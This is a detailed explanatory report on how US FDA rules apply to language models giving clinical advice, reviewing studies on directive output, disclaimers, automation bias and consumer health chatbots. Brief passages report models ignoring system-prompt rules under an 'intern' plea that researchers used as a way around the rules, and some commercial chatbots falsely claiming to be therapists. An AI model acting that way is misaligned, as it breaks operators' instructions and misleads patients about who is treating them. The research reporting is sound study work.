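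In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) gave the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 rules taken from the FDA's guidance, then asked for help with patients. The opening prompt described the model as a decision support tool that was used in a doctor's office and lacked FDA authorization because it was not a device. To keep that status, it could only support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, and could not replace or direct the professional's judgment. As an example of a violation, the prompt gave a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment directive, especially for an urgent decision about a severe acute illness.

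Each model then received three requests in turn. The first asked about preventive care for a patient. The second described one of five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or an opioid overdose). The third was a plea that included the words "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, so each percentage below is based on 25 responses. For the emergencies, they counted a response as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

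| Request | GPT-4, device-like responses | Llama 3, device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's score for preventive care makes the model look slightly better than it was. In four of the 25 runs, it began to give device-like advice and then replaced the text with an apology, probably because of a separate filter. The researchers intended the plea as a way around the rules, but it produced fewer device-like responses than the plain request before it.

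Some of the advice was suitable only for trained staff, such as GPT-4's suggestion of intravenous antibiotics and paracentesis (draining fluid from the abdomen through a needle) for sepsis. Other advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was suitable for a bystander. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of examples, in which Llama 3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

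The journal version, *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, appeared in March 2025. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the output was still device-like when the team also showed the models one or more examples of acceptable answers. The new title is better because it drops the word "non-compliance". The models did not follow the rules in a prompt, but under US law a product's status depends on what its maker intends, and neither company sold its model as decision support for that doctor's office.

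Testing emergencies also limits what the study can show about wording. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 even if it gives a list of options, so a model could hardly help with a cardiac arrest without becoming device-like. Weissman himself said that nobody has clearly defined a "time-critical emergency". The study therefore shows little about whether an instruction would stop a model from naming one antibiotic for an ordinary case of pneumonia. The preventive care results suggest that it sometimes might. Developers also have controls other than prompts, such as training the model differently or checking each answer before showing it.

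### How do current models word their answers?

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now far behind the best models. The closest thing to an update is *Curbside Chatbots*, a November 2026 audit in which Flathers, Noorily and colleagues put 19 mental health cases to 41 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and collected 35,055 answers. They wrote each case three ways: as a clinician's terse notes on a patient, as a relative's description and as the person's own account. They gave the models no rules, so the audit shows how models answer by default, not whether they follow instructions.

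The answers named an average of about 14 interventions, including support organizations and laboratory tests as well as treatments. They were much closer to the lists that the FDA accepts under Criterion 3 than to a single directive, although the questions did not ask the models to pick one option. The models also attached conditions to riskier drugs. Of 541 answers about generalized anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a sedative that can cause dependence), 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it was not the first choice.

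The same model tended to be more direct with clinicians than with anyone else. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. Among all answers that mentioned the drug, 70 of 240 to clinicians gave a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to patients and relatives. Including a dose makes it easier for a doctor to act without looking anything up, which is convenient but also removes an occasion to check the answer.

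Models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and in 66% of answers to clinicians. These figures are approximate, because the human coders who checked a sample often disagreed about whether an answer contained this advice, and the automated judge found it more often than they did. Even so, the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 gave this advice in 18% of its answers to clinicians, and Grok 4.3 gave it in 95%.

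Explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor, were much rarer, appearing in 11% of all answers and 6% of answers to clinicians. Twenty-one of the models included one in less than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

An earlier study, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), found that disclaimers were disappearing. The researchers took 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines and put each one three times to models from several years. They counted explicit statements about the model's limits as disclaimers, but not advice to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. Across all years, the share was lowest for questions about drug safety and interactions,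 at 2.5%, and not much higher for emergencies.

The trend is less regular than those averages suggest. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022, and in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Flash had a disclaimer rate of 57.2% while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 2.5%. The later audit did not find a clear pattern across generations either. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the 2025 study, but Grok 4.3 gave one in more than half of its answers to patients and relatives. The two sets of questions are too different for this to prove that xAI, Grok's developer, reversed its approach. But the variation among models of similar age suggests that disclaimers depend heavily on each developer's choices, which is another reason to treat them as weak evidence of intended use.

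### Do disclaimers and hedges affect trust?

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer. Their study did not test whether readers take any notice of one.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 members of the public. Four of the five groups first read cards about the risks of language models. Some cards dealt with health and others with AI in general, and some also explained why the risks arise. The fifth group saw only the standard disclaimer. Everyone then viewed the same scripted health conversations.

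The cards reduced trust by a little under half a standard deviation (d = -0.45), and the health-specific ones reduced it further. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading them, and people who disliked analytical thinking reported less. Because every group saw some kind of warning, the experiment cannot show whether the standard disclaimer had any effect. It also measured only self-reported trust, not what people did with a particular answer.

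Another approach is to display how uncertain the model is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), researchers showed people answers to medical questions with different kinds of uncertainty information and links for checking them. Some participants complained that they could not tell where the certainty values came from. Many of those who saw no uncertainty information checked the answers anyway because they knew AI makes mistakes, though the prominent links may also have encouraged them to do so.

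Some indirect evidence suggests that a confident style persuades. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade quiz-takers. The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models, and quiz-takers complied more with the models. According to the study, the models' confident style could plausibly explain the difference. However, the models' advice also differed from the humans' in other ways, and the quiz-takers were not making medical decisions.

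There is even less evidence for clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no studies that had directly tested whether fluent, confident language increases automation bias, though it describes the effect as plausible.

### Does a recommendation influence people more than a flag?

The best test of wording among clinicians predates ChatGPT. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people online in 2021. Each participant read eight call summaries from a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police.

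One group decided without AI. The others received output from GPT-2, an early language model, in one of two forms. In the prescriptive version, participants read that "our model thinks you should call for police help". In the descriptive version, they read only that the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence". Participants were told to contact the police only if they believed the man might turn violent, so the flag also suggested calling the police but left them to draw that conclusion themselves.

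The researchers also trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The table shows how much a suggestion or flag changed the odds that participants would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds did not change.

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
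|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

For example, if 30% of clinicians would call the police about a man without the model suggesting it, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that to about 54%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise it to about 40%.

Clinical training gave little protection against the biased model's recommendations. Among clinicians who saw them, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Clinicians who saw flags instead showed no clear disparity. This contrast is less certain than the overall difference in influence between recommendations and flags, because the confidence intervals for African-American men overlap considerably (1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations,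 0.76 to 1.65 with flags).

These results are good evidence that people follow an explicit instruction more readily than a warning that implies much the same thing. They do not show that flags lead to better decisions, because Adam and colleagues measured bias and adherence, not whether each choice was right. The flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, and if a model is usually correct, ignoring its advice more often can lead to worse decisions.

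The two versions also differed in more than their verbs. When the model favored medical help, the prescriptive group saw a recommendation, while the descriptive group saw no flag. The messages about the hotline calls were only one line long, whereas several paragraphs of medical reasoning with references might make a gentle suggestion as persuasive as a command.

### What happens when clinicians receive wrong advice?

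Newer trials use more realistic medical tasks, but they vary whether the advice is correct, not how it is worded. They can show how much clinicians rely on AI output, including output that contains no command.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

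Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered scores although reading them was optional. Because every physician had access to the recommendations, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than having no AI.

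A numerical estimate can also mislead. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short statement interpreting it. For some cases, the researchers deliberately used a wrong estimate, which differed by 33 to 80 percentage points from the version that agreed with the experts.

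Among residents in their first three years, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% with accurate estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones. For cases that were actually cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%. Among residents in their last two years, the share hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The study had ten residents in each group and used synthetic cases, so the exact figures carry little weight. Some of the effect may also have come from the interpretation statement, because every resident who saw a number also saw a statement.

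*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The 27 participants rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. An actual product might be wrong much less often, so radiologists would see fewer errors but might also be less suspicious of its suggestions.

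The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment because of a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgment, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This only partly supports the FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias. The sample was too small for a formal test.

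These percentages are not directly comparable. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI and the expert agreed, while the mammography figures cover only cases with a wrong suggestion. That difference may explain much of the gap.

### Do reasons and references make clinicians more careful?

Whether advice is worded gently or forcefully might matter less if clinicians used its stated basis to catch mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that references helped 46 dermatology physicians on average but could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. They also rated whether each source supported the answer.

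The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The more worrying result comes from the 48 cases where the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

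The physicians distinguished good support from bad, which Criterion 4 is meant to enable. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive references. Physicians who found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive, so the references may have caused less of the change than the percentages suggest.

Explanations have had similarly limited benefits. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that AI advice shifted the doses doctors chose, and that adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanation was did not correlate with whether it influenced them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations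 did not remove the harm.

Reliance in a clinic may also differ from reliance in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with real consultations. The researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without PreA and found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. An automated classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output, but it is weaker evidence about errors, because a few harmful mistakes could easily go unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

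### Does the legal line follow the risk?

In the hotline experiment, telling people what to do influenced them more than giving them a related fact. This supports the scale in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which ranks action-directing output above non-directive output. A developer who rewrites an instruction as a description may therefore reduce its influence, even if the model's underlying judgment stays the same. None of these experiments tested the much smaller change of replacing "start" with "consider".

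The experiments provide less support for the rule under Criterion 3 that separates a single answer from a list. The FDA originally justified that rule by arguing that people may accept a lone suggestion more readily than one of several. This is plausible, but no experiment described here gave clinicians the same advice both as a single drug and as a ranked list. A list could give a doctor reason to pause, but a doctor in a hurry might choose the top drug even if it is the wrong one.

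The results for risk estimates and suggested categories suggest that output can be unsafe even when it doesn't recommend an action. The junior residents made far worse decisions when the percentage they saw was wrong. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, which fits this evidence better than a policy that relies on the score being non-directive. The 2026 policy of enforcement discretion can still be reasonable if the scores are accurate, but their accuracy then matters more than their wording.

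Differences between clinicians may matter as much as differences in form. Criterion 3 does not distinguish between a first-year resident and a specialist, although a wrong estimate barely affected the senior residents in the breast imaging study. The mammography experiment suggests that it would not always be enough for a maker to restrict a tool to specialists.

A more useful experiment would present each answer from one language model as a command, a suggestion, a ranked list and a hedged list. It would include some wrong answers and randomly assign the versions to doctors with different levels of experience. Researchers would need to count the good advice that doctors rejected as well as the bad advice they followed. In the hotline experiment, the wording that reduced a biased model's influence also reduced an unbiased model's influence, and a regulator would want to know which effect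 is larger for drugs and diagnoses.

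## What applies when the answer goes to a patient?

The clinicians in those experiments could at least check a wrong answer against their training. Most patients cannot, and US law treats clinicians and patients differently. The exclusion for decision support covers only recommendations to a health care professional, whom the FDA defines as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. That includes a pharmacist or a respiratory therapist, but not a woman who manages her mother's pills, even if she knows the medications well.

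The FDA says in its January 2026 guidance that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". This applies even if the software meets the other three criteria.

This follows from Criterion 4's assumption that the reader can judge the basis of the advice. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper similarly suggests that functions for patients may need tighter controls because people without medical expertise are less likely to notice errors.

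Taken literally, the sentence in the guidance would cover any chatbot that has ever told someone which medicine to take. Yet hundreds of millions of people ask health questions of chatbots that have no FDA clearance.

### Why do general-purpose chatbots have no clearance?

The main reason is intended use. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can say it doesn't intend the chatbot for medical use, and cite its terms of use and marketing as evidence.

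MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. This describes the agency's practice better than the statute, which has no exemption for chatbots. The discussion paper doesn't settle the question, and Covington thinks formal policy may be months or years away.

The clearest statement from an FDA official is one Commissioner Marty Makary made on television on 6 January 2026, the day the agency released its new guidance. He said that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that he named ChatGPT and Google as examples and added, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He said the agency would not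 shut a product down over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns.

A company would be unwise to rely on the remark about ChatGPT. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that in August 2026 Representative Diana DeGette told a House hearing that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had assured her that some of the agency's major announcements from the past year were not guidance or policy. She was criticizing announcements made in journal articles, press releases and podcasts, and may not have asked about the ChatGPT remark. But there is no better reason to treat a television interview as policy. The remark also leaves open the hard question of when a chatbot stops "simply providing information".

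### What may unregulated software tell a patient?

Two FDA policies partly cover answers given to patients. The 2022 policy on device software treats patient education as a non-device function, even if the software selects information to suit the patient, as long as its maker doesn't intend it to perform a clinical assessment. One of its examples is software that helps patients think of questions for their doctor.

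The policy also extends enforcement discretion to functions that the FDA says "pose lower risk to the public". The FDA's *Step 7 Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA)*, part of an online questionnaire for developers, describes one large group of these functions as software that helps patients manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". The agency's list also includes simple symptom checkers, which use a checklist of common signs and symptoms to produce a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor.

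The other policy, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), goes a little further than the statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. It also leaves alone low-risk products that mention certain chronic diseases, if the claim is only that healthy choices may reduce the risk of the disease or help people live well with it. An app can therefore promote sleep and a balanced diet as ways to live well with type 2 diabetes, but the policy doesn't cover an app whose maker claims that it treats an anxiety disorder.

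The January 2026 revision mainly concerned sensors, such as a watch that estimates blood pressure. The FDA may treat these as wellness products if, among other conditions, they have no outputs that "prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management". That condition appears in a list for sensor products, so it doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot that only exchanges text. A broader passage excludes any product whose labeling, advertising, interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases, prompts that recommend clinical action, or treatment guidance. If this applied to every product, it would contradict the FDA's own diabetes example, so it is probably limited to sensors too. On either reading, a chatbot that names a likely disease and suggests a drug would be difficult to describe as a wellness product.

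When a reading is outside the usual range, the guidance lets a wellness product tell users that it may help to see a health care professional. But the message must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. So the watch can't say that the readings look like high blood pressure, but a chatbot with access to the same readings probably will if the user asks.

The policy's safety test does little to separate good chatbots from bad ones. To pass, a product must not be invasive, be implanted or use technology that may be dangerous without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. These criteria make sense for a massage device, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice meets the first two and might meet the third.

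The table shows how both policies apply to some things a chatbot might tell a patient, assuming the maker intends the software to give such answers.

| Answer to the patient | Closest FDA policy | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| "Chest tightness on exertion has several common causes" | Patient education | Not a device |
| "Going to bed at the same time each night may improve your sleep" | Healthy lifestyle | Not a device |
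| "Regular walks may help you live well with type 2 diabetes" | General wellness | Left alone |
| "Your symptoms could mean muscle strain, reflux or angina; see a doctor today" | Symptom checklists | Possibly a device; the FDA might leave it alone |
| "You probably have unstable angina; chew an aspirin now" | None | A device |
| "Take two more units of insulin tonight" | None | A device that needs clearance |

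The fourth row is the least certain because the FDA wrote its policy on symptom checkers for software with a fixed checklist, whose maker can review every possible result before sale. A language model could give the same list and then give the aspirin instruction two messages later.

### What do consumer health products claim?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published its guidance. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, and upload photos and files. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

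OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can help people understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. It says the product should support medical care rather than replace it and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* quotes similar wording from the fine print.

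Most of these uses are close to ones the FDA leaves alone. Preparing for an appointment closely resembles the agency's own example of patient education, and comparing insurance plans isn't medical.

Other parts of the announcement fit the disclaimer less well. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians helped shape how the model responds, including how urgently it should encourage users to follow up with a clinician. To judge urgency, the model has to assess how serious a particular person's symptoms might be, which is much of what a triage nurse does. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that the marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. A product that draws on a patient's laboratory results and clinical history can also give far more specific advice than a general reference work.

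OpenAI built and named ChatGPT Health for health questions, so the company can't use the best argument for an ordinary chatbot, that health is only one of the many subjects it covers. None of this proves that ChatGPT Health is a device.

Anthropic announced a rival, Claude for Healthcare, within days. It combines tools for businesses and consumers, according to Hooper Lundy's *HLB's Digital Health Blog* (2026). Anthropic said that US subscribers could connect their health records and laboratory results to Claude, which could summarize their medical history, explain results in plain language and suggest questions for a doctor. These uses are also close to patient education.

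Other companies are in different positions. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* points out that Amazon's Health AI is directly tied to a regulated provider or payer. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' readings into personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission, MedTech Dive reports.

Doctronic goes much further in Utah, where its AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved program in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. In the terms of the FDA's discussion paper, the software is now taking action rather than providing information. A state can decide who may renew a prescription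 under its own law, but it can't change the federal definition of a device.

### The 23andMe precedent

The FDA has acted before against a company that described its product as information for consumers. Customers of 23andMe paid $99 for a kit, mailed in saliva, and received genetic reports on 254 diseases and conditions and on their likely responses to certain drugs. The company said on its website that the health information was for research and educational purposes and not for diagnostic use.

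On 22 November 2013 the FDA sent 23andMe a warning letter telling it to stop marketing the service. The agency concluded that the service was a device, partly because the company had promoted it as a "first step in prevention" that would let customers act against serious diseases. The letter warned that a woman wrongly told she had a dangerous BRCA mutation might have unnecessary surgery, and that one falsely reassured might skip screening. It also warned that a patient told he was unusually sensitive to warfarin, a blood thinner, might change his own dose.

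23andMe never told anyone to have surgery or change a dose. The FDA was concerned about what customers might do after reading a result, so the lack of a directive did not protect the company, and the disclaimer did not protect it either.

In December 2013, 23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers but continued to sell ancestry reports and supply raw genetic data. To get FDA authorization, the company had to show that its tests were accurate and that ordinary people could understand the reports. In 2015 the agency authorized a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and in 2017 it authorized reports on genetic risk for ten conditions.

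The case has limits as a precedent for chatbots. A warning letter gives the FDA's view of the law, and because 23andMe complied, no court ruled on that view. Unlike the maker of an ordinary chatbot, 23andMe also analyzed saliva samples, sold a defined list of medical reports and had applied for clearance before it stopped answering the FDA's questions. ChatGPT Health is closer to 23andMe's service because its maker invites people to bring in medical data and promises to help them understand it, but it doesn't produce the test results itself.

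### How did UpDoc get its clearance?

UpDoc is a prescription-only app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, which is more directive than most chatbot answers. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281.

A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the app should respond to symptoms and high or low readings. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, in a text chat or by speaking to what the company calls the UpDoc Agent. The software applies the clinician's rule and gives the patient the new dose. It can also tell the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

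Several limits apply:

- By default, one adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20% in either direction, unless the clinician specifies otherwise.
- The dose can rise only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment protocol doesn't mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It does not try to diagnose the symptom.

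UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains. The FDA's clearance covers some future changes in advance, such as new languages and newly approved insulins, but all of them must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", according to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. If UpDoc wanted the language model to choose the dose, it would have to go back to the FDA.

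UpDoc did no clinical testing. It showed that the app was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator in which patients type their readings, and submitted tests of its software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. This is reasonable evidence for arithmetic that doctors already trust, but weaker evidence that the conversation is reliable. If the model records a spoken glucose reading of 118 as 180, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose even if it works correctly. The 20% limit reduces the harm from such a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

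In June 2026, six months after receiving clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". It defined its field, clinical AI, as "AI that delivers care that historically required a licensed clinician". The clearance is much narrower, covering insulin instructions within a plan that a licensed clinician has written.

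The announcement seems to conflict with what the government told MedTech Dive in September 2026. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, said the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices. The MedTech Dive article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive but doesn't mention his product's clearance.

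The difference probably comes from the definition. The FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" in a 2024 briefing for its advisers to mean a device in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc's algorithm produces the dose, and patients can enter their data by keypad without talking to the language model. The clearance documents mention voice and chat but never a language model. Both statements can be true under this definition, because UpDoc contains a language model but doesn't depend on one for its medical output. The FDA has not confirmed this explanation.

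McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* sees UpDoc's clearance as proof that a patient-facing language model can get through the FDA, but the clearance shows this only for a model that has very little to decide. It sets no precedent for a model that diagnoses patients or chooses their treatment on its own.

### Therapy chatbots and the FDA's advisers

The wellness policy is hardest to apply in mental health. Helping people manage stress is a wellness purpose and treating an anxiety disorder is a medical one, but an anxious person may not know which kind of help they need. A conversation about a bad week at work can also turn to panic attacks within a few messages.

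The FDA took this problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025, at the committee's second meeting, which dealt with devices that use generative AI to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. The first meeting, a year earlier, covered generative AI in medical devices generally, including how to test such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing for that meeting, cites an estimate of tens of thousands of apps that monitor or support mental health. The agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Most of the other products were sold as wellness apps without FDA review, and the agency acknowledges that users may not know the difference.

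The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical AI therapist that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then about versions that are sold without a prescription or make diagnoses on their own. Craven (2025) wrote in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that committee members "seemed shocked and, at times, lost for words" as they considered the questions. According to Mondaq, experts wanted the agency to treat products sold directly differently from prescription products with clinical oversight, and to draw a clearer line between devices and wellness products.

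The committee also heard about products whose makers do not try to go through the FDA. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health. A chatbot's claim to be a therapist is fairly direct evidence of a medical purpose, unless its maker can show that the claim was accidental or part of fiction the user requested.

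MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has since started a pilot, TEMPO, that lets selected companies put some of this technology into use and collect real-world data before it is authorized. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The agency also plans to issue guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

### Do chatbots help people make medical decisions?

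The best evidence on this comes from an experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source of information, which for most people was a search engine.

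| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People given a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they did worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

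The models had the knowledge, but much of it was lost in their conversations with participants. Participants often left important details out of their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words, but one was advised to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

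The three models are old, and a current one may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, so they may have taken less care than people who were ill. Even so, the gap between the models' scores and the users' scores is so large that regulators should not conclude from any exam result that a chatbot is safe for patients. The FDA already has a better method in the comprehension studies it wanted from 23andMe and the usability tests it reviewed for UpDoc.

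The FDA prefers that clinicians get a list rather than a single answer, but the results also raise a problem with extending that preference to patients. Many of Bean's participants saw the right condition among several and didn't pick it. A patient with a brain hemorrhage needs to hear "call an ambulance now". A careful list that ends with migraine could be more dangerous than that single answer, yet the list is more likely to escape regulation under the FDA's policies.

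### Access to information and the weight of a disclaimer

Many people ask a chatbot about their health because they can't easily ask anyone else. In STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a group of clinical safety researchers call patients' access to care in the United States "abysmal" and expect chatbots to bring better advice at little or no cost, but warn of serious gaps in safety. Without a chatbot's imperfect answer, someone facing a three-week wait for an appointment may get no answer in the meantime.

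Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, an opinion piece from an advocacy group, argues that the rules discourage companies from improving their chatbots' diagnoses. Because device status depends on intent, a company that deliberately makes such improvements creates evidence that it intends the chatbot to diagnose, so leaving the weakness alone is legally safer. This is a real defect in the current rules. The piece's claim that AI consistently outperforms most doctors at diagnosis is less convincing. That may be true of a model working alone, but in the Oxford trial the people who asked a model for help did not get the benefit of that advantage.

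There is also some evidence that regulators overestimate how badly people react to medical information. After the 23andMe letter, Robert Green and Nita Farahany argued in *Nature* that the FDA was being too cautious, because studies of people who received genetic risk results had found little lasting distress and few drastic decisions. But a genetic risk is long-term, and most people discuss it with a doctor before doing anything irreversible, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may act within minutes.

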